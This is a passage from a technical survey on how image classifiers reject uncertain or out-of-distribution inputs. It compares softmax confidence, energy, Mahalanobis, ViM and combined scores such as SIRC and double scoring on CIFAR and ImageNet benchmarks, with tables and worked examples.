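Flat-minima training gave the best ranking of predictions in every row. Its gains of 0.03 to 0.05 are larger than those from most of the scores in this section, and it does not require knowing the shift in advance. But it did not fully offset the effect of corruption, since ResNet110 with flat minima had a lower failure AUROC on corrupted images than the ordinary version had on clean ones. Because the three training methods also produce different classifiers, failure AUROC alone is not enough to determine how much lower the selective risk would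 be on corrupted images.

Flat minima improved MSP's detection of unseen classes for all three networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the results were mixed for training on CIFAR-100. AUROC then rose from 0.780 to 0.815 for WideResNet, but fell from 0.742 to 0.729 for ResNet110 and from 0.768 to 0.713 for DenseNet.

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* is based on the idea that networks become overconfident by fitting unusual training images too closely. Once a network classifies an image correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by lengthening the logit vector without changing its direction, which raises confidence without any new evidence. The method therefore uses only the vector's direction for its confidence score, dividing the largest logit by the vector's length. This score resembles the normalised logits of Cattelan and Silva, except that it does not subtract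 the average logit first.

The training protects the direction from unusual images:

1. The method keeps the mean and variance of the features for up to 20,000 recent, correctly classified images.
2. It compares each training image with the closest entry in this store and converts the distance into a typicalness value τ, which is 1 for the most typical image in the current batch and 0 for the least typical.
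3. It sets the length of the logit vector to a value T between 10 and 100, with a larger T for less typical images, and computes the cross-entropy.
4. The total loss is τ times this cross-entropy plus 1 − τ times the ordinary one.

Giving unusual images a longer vector reduces their influence on the direction, which later serves as the confidence score. Suppose the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the first class is correct. With T = 10, the logits are 8 and 6, the probability of the first class is 0.88, and training still improves the direction. With T = 100, the logits are 80 and 60 and the loss is practically zero, so training barely changes the direction.

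The CIFAR-100 results for ResNet110 show how the method compares with flat minima. The mixed test adds an equal number of house numbers, all of which the system should reject:

| Training and score | AURC, familiar images | Failure AUROC, familiar images | AURC, mixed test | Failure AUROC, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 0.100 | 0.841 | 0.376 | 0.840 |
| Typicalness-aware learning | 0.091 | 0.854 | 0.348 | 0.879 |
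| Flat minima | 0.070 | 0.872 | 0.345 | 0.849 |
| Both | 0.073 | 0.855 | 0.321 | 0.885 |

Typicalness-aware learning alone improves on ordinary training but has a slightly worse AURC than flat minima on the mixed test. The same holds for the other two convolutional networks in the comparison. The paper's claim of an AURC more than 5% better than the previous best method on CIFAR-100 holds for this network only when the two methods are combined. The combination ranks familiar images somewhat worse than flat minima alone, so its advantage comes from the house-number images.

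On ImageNet, typicalness-aware learning lowered AURC from 0.073 to 0.065 on familiar images, and from 0.351 to 0.338 when half the test images showed textures from outside the known classes. Using entropy instead of MSP on the ordinary network gave about half of the second improvement without retraining. None of these tests included corrupted images of familiar classes, so they provide no evidence about covariate shift.

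### Learning to reject from a known shift

A rejection model can also learn from examples of shift, if developers have some. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested whether such a model also works on shifts that developers did not foresee, using a system that answers questions about a passage of text. The system was trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and its softmax probabilities were too high on questions from other collections.

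Kamath and colleagues left the question-answering system unchanged and trained a small separate model to predict whether the system's answers were wrong. The model's inputs were the system's highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on a mix of questions from SQuAD and one other dataset, the known shift. They then tested it on a mix of questions from SQuAD and a different dataset, the unknown shift, and averaged the results over pairs drawn from five such datasets.

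At 80% accuracy among the accepted answers, the system answered 56% of the questions with the rejection model and 48% with a threshold on its own softmax probability. So seeing how the system behaved on one unfamiliar collection helped with another. Kalita and Singh found almost no such transfer from other corruptions to noise. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that Kamath's collections resemble each other more than blur resembles noise. They all consist of questions whose answers appear in a passage, and overconfidence may look similar across them. Kalita and Singh's gain of 0.067 from training on other kinds of noise is consistent with this explanation.

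## Scores built to recognise unseen classes

Softmax confidence only compares the known classes with each other. Researchers in OOD detection have instead looked for scores that measure how much an input resembles the training data. The best-known are post-hoc, so developers can add them to a trained network without changing its weights. These scores use the level of the logits, the position of the feature vector, or both.

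### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest of these scores is the largest raw logit. A close relative is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed:

maximum logit = z_top

negative energy = ln [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The largest logit dominates the sum, so negative energy is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most ln K. Both scores assume that familiar inputs produce higher logits than unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence loses this information, because its logarithm is the difference between the two scores and their shared level cancels:

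ln MSP = maximum logit − negative energy

Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an MSP of 1.0 and a house-number image with an MSP of 0.99. The two images have negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

Training partly supports the assumption. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the true class's logit up by as much as it pushes the other logits down combined, so the largest logit of a training image tends to grow. Liu and colleagues go further and describe energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. That would be true if the network had learned a density proportional to exp(negative energy), but ordinary training does not enforce this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

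In their main test, Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images and measured what share of unseen images it accepted. Averaged over six image sets, this false acceptance rate was 51% for MSP and 33% for energy. The outlier AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unseen one, was only slightly higher for energy (0.919) than for MSP (0.909). Energy had a lower AUROC than MSP on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers.

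### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the features and ignores the logits:

1. Developers compute the average feature vector μ_k of the training images in each class k.
2. They compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how features vary around their class averages.
3. For a new image with features f, the squared distance to class k is (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k).
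4. The confidence score is minus the smallest of these distances.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance.

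Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version in 2021 to improve the detection of near-OOD images. It also fits a single normal distribution to all training images, whatever their class, and subtracts the distance to that distribution:

relative distance = smallest class distance − distance to the overall average

This removes variation unrelated to class, which could otherwise hide the small differences between an unseen class and a similar known one.

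The nearest-neighbour score does not assume any particular distribution. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it as the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour. The usual version first divides every feature vector by its length:

nearest-neighbour score = −‖f/‖f‖ − n_k‖

Here n_k is the k-th nearest normalised feature vector in the training set. The only assumption is that familiar images have training images near them in feature space. But the system has to store and search the training features.

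### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, assume that the features of familiar images lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. An unfamiliar image may then have a large component outside this subspace. The final layer discards much of that component when it computes the logits, so Wang and colleagues measure it directly:

1. They shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need a constant term.
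2. They find the D directions in which the training features are largest, using the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X is a training image.
3. They remove the part of a new image's feature vector that lies in these D directions. The length of what remains is the residual.
4. They multiply the residual by a constant α to get a "virtual logit". They choose α so that the virtual logit and the maximum logit have the same average on training images.
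5. They add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the outlier score.

For a network with 768 features, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses 512 main directions, which leaves 256 for the residual.

Suppose the average maximum logit is 10 and the average residual is 5, so α = 2. Two new images each have one logit of 10 and others low enough to ignore. If their residuals are 4 and 7, their virtual logits are 8 and 14. The virtual class then gets a probability of 0.12 for the first image and 0.98 for the second, although both images have the same MSP.

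Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by

α × residual − negative energy

The residual alone ignores which class an image resembles. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why it did poorly on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals that differ from the known classes only in fine details. On one ImageNet network, ViM's average outlier AUROC over four sets of unseen images was 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier scoring method.

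### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network has only two features. Apes form a cloud centred on (2, 0) and bears form one centred on (−2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The logit for "ape" is twice the first feature, and the logit for "bear" is minus twice the first feature. If apes and bears are equally common, the softmax probabilities are exactly right for familiar images.

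One system accepts images with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of at least 0.8. Another accepts images with a squared Mahalanobis distance of at most 6, a threshold that accepts at least 95% of familiar images.

| Image | Features | Prediction | MSP | Maximum logit | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gorilla | (2, 0.5) | ape | 0.9997 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Half-hidden gorilla | (−0.2, 0) | bear | 0.69 | 0.4 | 3.24 |
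| Meerkat | (3, 6) | ape | 0.99999 | 6 | 37 |

Softmax confidence and the distance score each accept one wrong prediction. Softmax confidence rejects the half-hidden gorilla, which is near the decision boundary, but accepts the meerkat. The distance score does the reverse, because the gorilla's features are common in the training data and the meerkat's are not.

The maximum logit does not help detect the meerkat, because it is higher for the meerkat than for the clear gorilla. The logits ignore the second feature, which is where the meerkat is unusual. ViM would detect the meerkat because, with one main direction, the residual is the size of the second feature, which is 6 for the meerkat and 0.8 for an average training image.

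The relative distance fails here, though. The second feature adds the same amount to the class distance and the overall distance, so it cancels out. The relative distance is −0.8 for both the clear gorilla and the meerkat, and 3.2 for the half-hidden gorilla. Subtracting the variation that all classes share helps only if the unseen class differs in other directions.

If the third image shows a gorilla in thick fog instead of a meerkat, and the fog has changed only the second feature, the prediction "ape" is correct. Softmax confidence then leads to the right decision on all three images, while the distance score leads to the wrong one on two of them.

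### Why a good outlier detector can miss errors

Tests of OOD detection use the outlier label, which ignores whether the prediction is right. This can reverse the ranking of two scores:

| Image | Logits (ape, bear) | Prediction | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gorilla | 6, 0 | right | 0.998 | 6 |
| Half-hidden gorilla | 8, 8.5 | wrong | 0.62 | 8.5 |
| Meerkat | 4, 1 | wrong | 0.95 | 4 |

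The maximum logit ranks both gorillas above the meerkat, so its outlier AUROC is 1. But it ranks the wrong prediction for the half-hidden gorilla above the correct prediction for the other gorilla, so its failure AUROC is 0.5. MSP has an outlier AUROC of 0.5 and a failure AUROC of 1.

More generally, outlier AUROC is an average over the familiar images that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong:

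outlier AUROC = acc × A + (1 − acc) × B

Here acc is the accuracy on familiar images, A is the AUROC for separating correct predictions from images of unseen classes, and B is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions on familiar images from images of unseen classes. Raising B does not by itself improve failure detection, since it only changes the order of two groups that the system should reject. It may make failure detection worse if the score raises B by moving wrong predictions above correct ones.

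A test must include altered images of familiar classes, such as the gorilla in fog, to measure how many correct predictions a detector would discard. Many test sets also take their unseen classes from a different source than the training images. A detector can then do well by reacting to differences in style, such as lighting or image quality, without recognising that the class is new.

### ImageNet-OOD

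Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to separate new classes from new styles. The 1,000 standard ImageNet classes belong to a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, whose creators gathered all the images by the same procedure. Yang and colleagues took unseen classes from this collection and removed the doubtful ones:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes, along with any broader or narrower versions of them. "Frozen dessert", for instance, includes the known class "ice cream".
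2. They removed all organisms, because the collection's categories for living things overlap. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, although the hierarchy does not link the two.
3. They removed classes that could count as new varieties of a known one. If a classifier knows only dogs and vehicles, it may really have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably familiar.
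4. They inspected the remaining candidates by hand and dropped those that people could not reliably tell from a known class, such as violas and violins.

The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. For comparison, they used OpenImage-O, for which Wang and colleagues had selected Flickr photographs of unseen classes.

| Score | Outlier AUROC, OpenImage-O | Outlier AUROC, ImageNet-OOD | Failure AUROC, ImageNet-OOD |
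|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.550 |

ViM outperformed MSP by 0.043 on OpenImage-O but had no lead on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight newer scores improved on MSP by as much as 0.01. MSP outperformed all eight at failure detection, which also counts misclassified ImageNet images as errors.

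The maximum logit's small advantage came only from keeping more of the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. Its AUROC for separating these images from unseen classes was 0.618, compared with 0.547 for MSP. For separating correct predictions from unseen classes, its AUROC was 0.863, slightly below MSP's 0.869. It was also worse at separating correct from wrong predictions on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.777 compared with 0.864 for MSP.

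In several experiments, the newer scores responded more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. They used a separately trained network to match groups of images from the two sets by their distance from ordinary ImageNet images. Energy and ViM flagged renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new classes at the same distance. The difference was not statistically significant for MSP.

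They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. MSP ranked the zoomed image above 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Energy ranked it above 84% of them and ViM above only 62%, although both had ranked the original photograph above 99% of them.

To measure the practical cost, Yang and colleagues set each threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images and counted how many correct predictions it also rejected:

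| Score | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Maximum logit | 18% | 66% | 59% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis | 59% | 92% | 80% |
| Nearest neighbour | 58% | 92% | 83% |

MSP already discards over half of the correct predictions on corrupted images, and every other score in the table discards more.

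Some detectors respond to image style even in untrained networks. When Yang and colleagues gave networks random weights, the scores tended to mark blurred images as outliers and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD, the scores performed at chance, as they should when the network has learned nothing.

ImageNet-OOD is good evidence that much of the progress on earlier tests came from detecting changes in style. These scores may still sometimes recognise new classes better than MSP does. The test excludes all living things, which would include many natural near-OOD cases, and none of the 13 networks was a transformer.

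Moving the threshold does not solve the problem if unseen classes and altered familiar images get the same scores. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that energy and Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10 networks separated altered or foreign images from ordinary ones, but overlapped heavily between different kinds of shift. They also proved that for almost any single-number score, including MSP, different distributions of images can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. A rejection system does not need to identify the kind of shift as long as its score separates right predictions from wrong ones. The overlap still matters for outlier scores because the classifier may be right about many of the altered images but is always wrong about the unseen classes.

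### Mahalanobis++ and near-OOD images

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If features followed the assumed normal distributions, their lengths would vary little. On many networks they vary a great deal, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors get small distances whether they are familiar or not.

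This happens because short vectors usually deviate less in every direction. Halving every deviation from a class average quarters the squared distance, so an image that activates the network only weakly can appear more typical than most training images. Müller and Hein use this to explain why the score often fails on plain black or single-coloured images, which should be easy to reject.

Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distances. They tested it on 44 ImageNet networks. The next table gives results for NINCO, a set of unseen classes that its creators checked to remove images of known ones. It shows the percentage of NINCO images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, so lower is better:

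| Score | Average of 44 networks | SwinV2-B | ResNet-50 | ViT-B (augreg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.9 | 48.2 | 76.0 | 56.8 |
| Maximum logit | 55.2 | 38.6 | 78.6 | 45.4 |
| Energy | 58.6 | 38.3 | 94.7 | 45.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.5 | 57.2 | 83.7 | 67.7 |
| ViM | 54.9 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 38.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8 | 58.2 | 69.9 | 31.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 35.2 |
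| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9 | 31.3 | 61.0 | 35.7 |

On average, Mahalanobis++ still accepts 43% of the unseen NINCO images, though this is 16 percentage points fewer than MSP. Its gain over ordinary Mahalanobis is largest for networks whose feature lengths vary most, such as SwinV2-B. ViT-B's features already fit the assumptions fairly well, and normalising them makes the result slightly worse.

These gains are much larger than anything on ImageNet-OOD, and several differences between the studies could explain this. Müller and Hein included transformers and other recent networks. Many of these, such as SwinV2-B, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and may have learned some of the "unseen" classes there. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 also improved without it. NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues warn that such sets may contain hidden changes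 in style. Evaluating Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet-OOD would help settle the question.

The results also use the outlier label, so they don't measure how well Mahalanobis++ detects errors. The 44 networks have an average accuracy of 84.4%, or about 15.6 errors per 100 familiar images. A threshold that accepts 95 of those 100 images can reject at most 5 of the errors, so it accepts at least two thirds of them, however good the score is.

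### The case for OOD detection

Outlier scores have uses besides rejection. For example, a developer who wants to retrain a model on new classes needs to find examples of those classes specifically, and misclassified images of a known class, such as gorillas, don't help.

Scores built to recognise unseen classes also have a legitimate role in failure detection. An image from an unseen class is both an outlier and a failure. The new-class tests of Jaeger and colleagues leave out misclassified images from familiar classes, so the outlier and failure labels match on every image. An advantage in such a test is therefore an advantage at detecting errors.

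This argument does not support using the maximum logit or energy on ImageNet-OOD, because MSP was slightly better at separating correct predictions from unseen classes. The argument is stronger for far-OOD images. Jaeger and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them with unseen photographs from TinyImageNet. The maximum logit lowered a convolutional network's AURC from 0.321 to 0.270, and Mahalanobis distance lowered a vision transformer's from 0.255 to 0.222. But both scores did slightly worse than MSP when the unseen images were house numbers.

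Jaeger and colleagues also found that these scores generally perform worse than softmax baselines under covariate shift. Using one alone therefore makes sense only if most errors are likely to come from unseen classes.

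## Combining two scores in one rejection rule

Thresholding softmax confidence accepts some images from unseen classes, and thresholding outlier scores rejects many altered images that the classifier gets right. A system that uses both scores may avoid some of these mistakes, but it needs a rule for weighing one against the other. If developers knew the relevant probabilities, they could derive the best rule from the penalty for each kind of mistake, much as Chow did for known classes.

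### The best rule for known and unseen classes

*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) extends Chow's approach to a mixture of known and unseen classes. The loss is *a* for rejecting an input from a known class, *b* for accepting an input from an unseen class, and 1 − *a* − *b* for a wrong answer on an accepted input from a known class.

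Write p_known(x) for the density of known-class inputs at x, which measures how common inputs like x are among them, and p_unseen(x) for the density of unseen-class inputs. The derivation compares the two possible decisions:

1. Accepting x adds (1 − a − b) × p_known(x) × (1 − max p(k|x)) to the expected cost for possible wrong answers, and b × p_unseen(x) for possible unseen classes.
2. Rejecting x adds a × p_known(x).
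3. The system should reject when accepting costs more. Dividing both sides by p_known(x) gives the rule.

reject if (1 − a − b) × (1 − max p(k|x)) + b × p_unseen(x)/p_known(x) > a

Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.3 and the top class probability is 0.9. If the density ratio is 0.1, the left side is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so the system should accept. If the ratio is 1, the left side is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so it should reject. The decision changes at a ratio of 0.5. If the top class probability is 1, the decision changes at a ratio of about 0.67. If the probability is below 0.6, the system should reject at any ratio.

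The boundary between acceptance and rejection is therefore a sloping straight line when the top class probability is plotted against the density ratio. Franc and colleagues also derive a linear rule in *SCOD* (2024). A threshold on either quantity alone gives a vertical or horizontal line, which matches the best rule only in special cases.

The rule is closely related to Chow's. Suppose a share u of all inputs comes from unseen classes, every wrong answer costs 1 and every rejection costs c. The probability that the predicted class is right is then

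max p(k|x) / [1 + u/(1 − u) × p_unseen(x)/p_known(x)]

and the system should reject when this falls below 1 − c. For a top class probability of 0.9 and a density ratio of 1, the result is 0.81 if a tenth of the inputs come from unseen classes and 0.45 if half do. With c = 0.2, the same image deserves acceptance in the first case and rejection in the second. The best rule thus depends on how common unseen classes are, which developers seldom know in advance.

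The density ratio is harder to estimate than the top class probability. Softmax gives an estimate of that probability, but p_unseen(x) describes images from classes that nobody has collected. Developers can use an outlier score in its place if they assume that unseen classes lie where training images are rare. The assumption fails if, for example, meerkats are an unseen class and a meerkat's features resemble those of the bears in the training set. No formula for combining the scores can then recover the missing information.

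### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, start from a softmax score and let a second score change the ranking only when it is unusually low. Their method is called SIRC, for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. With S as the softmax score, S_max as its highest possible value and T as the second score, the formula is

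SIRC = −(S_max − S) × [1 + exp(−s(T − m))]

The constants m and s set where the second score starts to matter and how sharply. Xia and Bouganis set m three standard deviations below the average of T on familiar images, and s to 1 divided by the standard deviation. If t is the number of standard deviations by which T exceeds its average, and S is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the formula becomes

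SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × [1 + exp(−3 − t)]

The expression in square brackets is 1.05 for an image with an average second score, 2 for one three standard deviations below average and 8.4 for one five standard deviations below. An image with an MSP of 0.99 and t = −5 gets a score of −0.084, the same as an average image with an MSP of 0.92. Between t = −1 and t = 1 the expression only varies from 1.14 to 1.02, so familiar images almost always keep their softmax order and change places only when their MSPs are nearly tied.

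For the second score, Xia and Bouganis use either the sum of the absolute feature values or the negative residual from ViM. Neither helps much in identifying which familiar images the classifier gets wrong, so the formula gives the second score little influence on familiar images.

They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes five times and tested it with nine sets of unseen images. The table gives the AUROC for separating right predictions from familiar errors and from unseen classes, including the set most similar to the known classes and a set of synthetic noise:

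| Score | Familiar errors | Unseen, average of nine sets | Unseen, most similar classes | Synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.893 |
| Residual alone | 0.476 | 0.585 | 0.443 | 0.913 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 0.904 | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.982 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 | 0.789 | 0.998 |

SIRC kept MSP's ability to detect errors on familiar classes, which energy and ViM partly lost. But over 60% of its average gain on unseen classes came from the noise images, and most of the rest came from textures. It did not help with the unseen classes most similar to the familiar ones. SIRC is at least robust to a bad second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone was worse than chance, at 0.381, but adding it to MSP lowered performance by only 0.002.

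Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of images from unknown classes and the penalty for accepting them. MSP did best when most of the risk came from misclassifying images of known classes, and the other methods improved relative to it as images from unknown classes mattered more. The version of SIRC that uses entropy and the residual beat MSP most consistently. Energy and ViM beat MSP only when many of the images were plainly different from the known classes.

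SIRC multiplies the softmax uncertainty, whereas the best rule adds a separate penalty for unfamiliarity. The difference matters when softmax is extremely confident. The meerkat in the earlier two-feature example had an MSP of 0.99999 and a residual of 6. SIRC multiplies its uncertainty by about 280, which only lowers the score to −0.0017. To reject the meerkat, the system would also have to reject every typical image with an MSP below about 0.998. SIRC gives any image with an MSP of exactly 1 the highest possible score, however unfamiliar the image is.

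Later tests on transformers were less favourable. Shin and Kim found that SIRC with the residual lowered the failure AUROC of a ViT-B/16 from 0.854 to 0.847, averaged over many shifted versions of ImageNet. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested SIRC and the practical version of Narasimhan and colleagues' rule on mixtures of familiar and unseen images. With the residual as the second score and far-OOD images in the mix, both methods improved the AURC of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, from 0.368 to 0.355 and 0.357. On an ImageNet transformer, both worsened it from 0.098 to 0.103. The two formulas gave nearly the same results, so the choice of second score probably matters more than how the scores are combined.

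### Comparing right predictions with wrong ones

SIRC treats known and unseen classes as separate problems. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, instead divide inputs into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, whatever the reason. They base their scores on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the prediction is right and that it is wrong. Let p_right(x) be the density of x among right predictions and p_wrong(x) its density among wrong ones. According to the lemma, the best score is the likelihood ratio

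p_right(x) / p_wrong(x)

or any score that ranks inputs in the same order. Among all rules that reject the same share of right predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

Suppose a rule accepts region A, where the ratio is 2, and rejects region B, where it is 5, and each region holds 1% of all right predictions. Region A then holds 0.5% of all wrong predictions, and region B holds 0.2%. Accepting B instead of A would keep the same share of right predictions and let through fewer wrong ones. Such a swap can improve any rule except one that accepts the highest ratios first.

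Ranking by the lemma's likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by the probability of being right, as in Chow's rule. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a prediction is right equal the ratio multiplied by accuracy/(1 − accuracy), a factor that is the same for every input. This equivalence lets Heng and Soh prove that MSP is optimal when it equals the true probability of being right, and that the gap between the top two logits is optimal if the remaining classes also have negligible probability.

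What changes is the quantity that developers estimate. Heng and Soh take labelled training images, divide them by whether the classifier gets them right, and compare a new image with both groups. Their first score, Δ-MDS, adapts the Mahalanobis distance. It uses one set of class averages and one covariance matrix for the right predictions, and another set for the wrong ones:

Δ-MDS = squared distance to the nearest "wrong" class average − squared distance to the nearest "right" one

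Their second score, Δ-KNN, uses nearest neighbours and assumes no particular distribution. If u is the distance to the k-th nearest right prediction and v the distance to the k-th nearest wrong one, then

Δ-KNN = ln v − ln u

The logarithms come from a standard density estimate. In a space with d dimensions, the density around a point is roughly proportional to k/(N × distance^d), where N is the number of stored images. The logarithm of the ratio of two such estimates is d × (ln v − ln u) plus a constant, so Δ-KNN ranks images in the same order as the density ratio. An image at a distance of 2 from the right predictions and 4 from the wrong ones scores 0.69, and swapping the distances gives −0.69. In practice, Heng and Soh average the logarithms over the k nearest neighbours, with k between 25 and 50.

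They then add the logit gap, multiplied by a weight that keeps either score from dominating. They prove that the sum is optimal under the strong assumption that each score is optimal for its own model of the densities and the true densities are products of those models. If both scores were optimal for the true densities, they would already rank every input identically, and adding them would not change the ranking. The sum helps in practice because the two scores are imperfect in different ways.

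Heng and Soh tested the scores on ordinary ImageNet images and on mixtures of ordinary and shifted ones. The shifted images were corrupted copies, sketches and a newly collected test set. They used EVA and CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. The table gives the average normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one:

| Score | EVA | CLIP |
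|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| Logit gap | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.284 | 0.619 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.282 | 0.567 |
| SIRC | 0.295 | 0.913 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.180 | 0.263 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.188 | 0.235 |
| Δ-MDS and logit gap | 0.157 | 0.193 |
| Δ-KNN and logit gap | 0.166 | 0.187 |

Comparing an image with wrong predictions as well as right ones lowers the normalised AURC of both distance scores by more than half on CLIP and by about a third on EVA. But the logit gap alone does about as well, so the combination should be judged by its improvement over the gap, which is 0.015 on EVA and 0.052 on CLIP. Heng and Soh report that their methods also did best on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, so the result is less likely to depend on very large training sets.

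On Amazon reviews by new users, the best combination used MSP instead of the logit gap and lowered AURC only from 0.139 to 0.136. The softmax or logit score therefore still has to suit the network, as it does when used alone.

These methods need examples of wrong predictions. CLIP was not trained specifically on ImageNet and misclassifies about a fifth of its images, so it provides plenty of examples. A network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly provides few, a difficulty ConfidNet also faces. Held-out labelled images can help, and Δ-KNN does not need many. On ordinary ImageNet images, the combination with CLIP had a normalised AURC of 0.187 with all the labelled data, 0.229 with 1% and 0.245 with 0.1% (about one image per class), compared with 0.246 for the logit gap alone.

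Heng and Soh point out that p_right and p_wrong include shifted inputs, so the theory covers every kind of shift, but both are estimated from unshifted images. If heavy fog causes errors in a part of feature space with no stored images, the nearest right and wrong predictions are both far away and the score is nearly uninformative. The evidence that the scores work under covariate shift therefore comes from the experiments rather than the lemma.

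### Double scoring

Li and colleagues use a separate threshold for each score, a method they call double scoring. Their system accepts a prediction only if the outlier score and the softmax score both reach their thresholds, so developers don't need to put the scores on a common scale.

On the chart of top class probability and density ratio, two thresholds accept a rectangle, whereas the best rule has a sloping boundary. With the costs used earlier, suppose the system accepts inputs with a probability of at least 0.7 and a ratio of at most 0.5. It accepts an image with values of 0.7 and 0.5, which the best rule would reject because its left side is 0.30, above the cost of 0.2. It rejects an image with values of 0.98 and 0.6, which the best rule would accept because the left side is only 0.19. In such cases, double scoring makes worse decisions than the best rule even if both estimates are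 exact.

Li and colleagues define two measures for systems with two thresholds. DS-F1 uses precision, the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets right, and recall, the share of all known-class inputs that the system accepts and the classifier gets right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a test contains 900 familiar images, of which the classifier classifies 810 correctly, and 100 meerkats. If a pair of thresholds accepts 780 correct predictions, 30 errors on familiar images and 20 meerkats, precision is 0.94, recall is 0.87 and F1 is 0.90. Even a perfect pair would reach only 0.95, because the 90 errors on familiar images lower recall whether or not the system rejects them.

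DS-AURC summarizes performance over the whole range of thresholds. It finds the lowest selective risk that any threshold pair achieves at each share of known-class inputs the system accepts, then averages these risks. Its coverage therefore leaves out the unseen images, unlike coverage in an ordinary risk-coverage curve.

Neither measure can be worse for two scores than for one. Setting the outlier threshold so low that it rejects nothing reproduces the softmax rule, and setting the softmax threshold that low reproduces the outlier rule. The best pair of thresholds on the test set must therefore do at least as well as the better score alone. Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee that "adopting double scoring never worsens evaluation outcomes". The guarantee comes from how the measures are defined and doesn't extend to a developer who has to choose thresholds before seeing the test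 data. DS-AURC especially favors double scoring because the thresholds can change at every coverage. Pairing MSP with itself adds no information, yet it lowered the reported value on CIFAR-100 and near-OOD images from 0.2026 to 0.2024.

Small improvements in DS-AURC therefore mean little, but some of those that Li and colleagues report are large. The next table gives DS-AURC for MSP and an added outlier score:

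| Scores | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.202 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| With energy | 0.198 | 0.342 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
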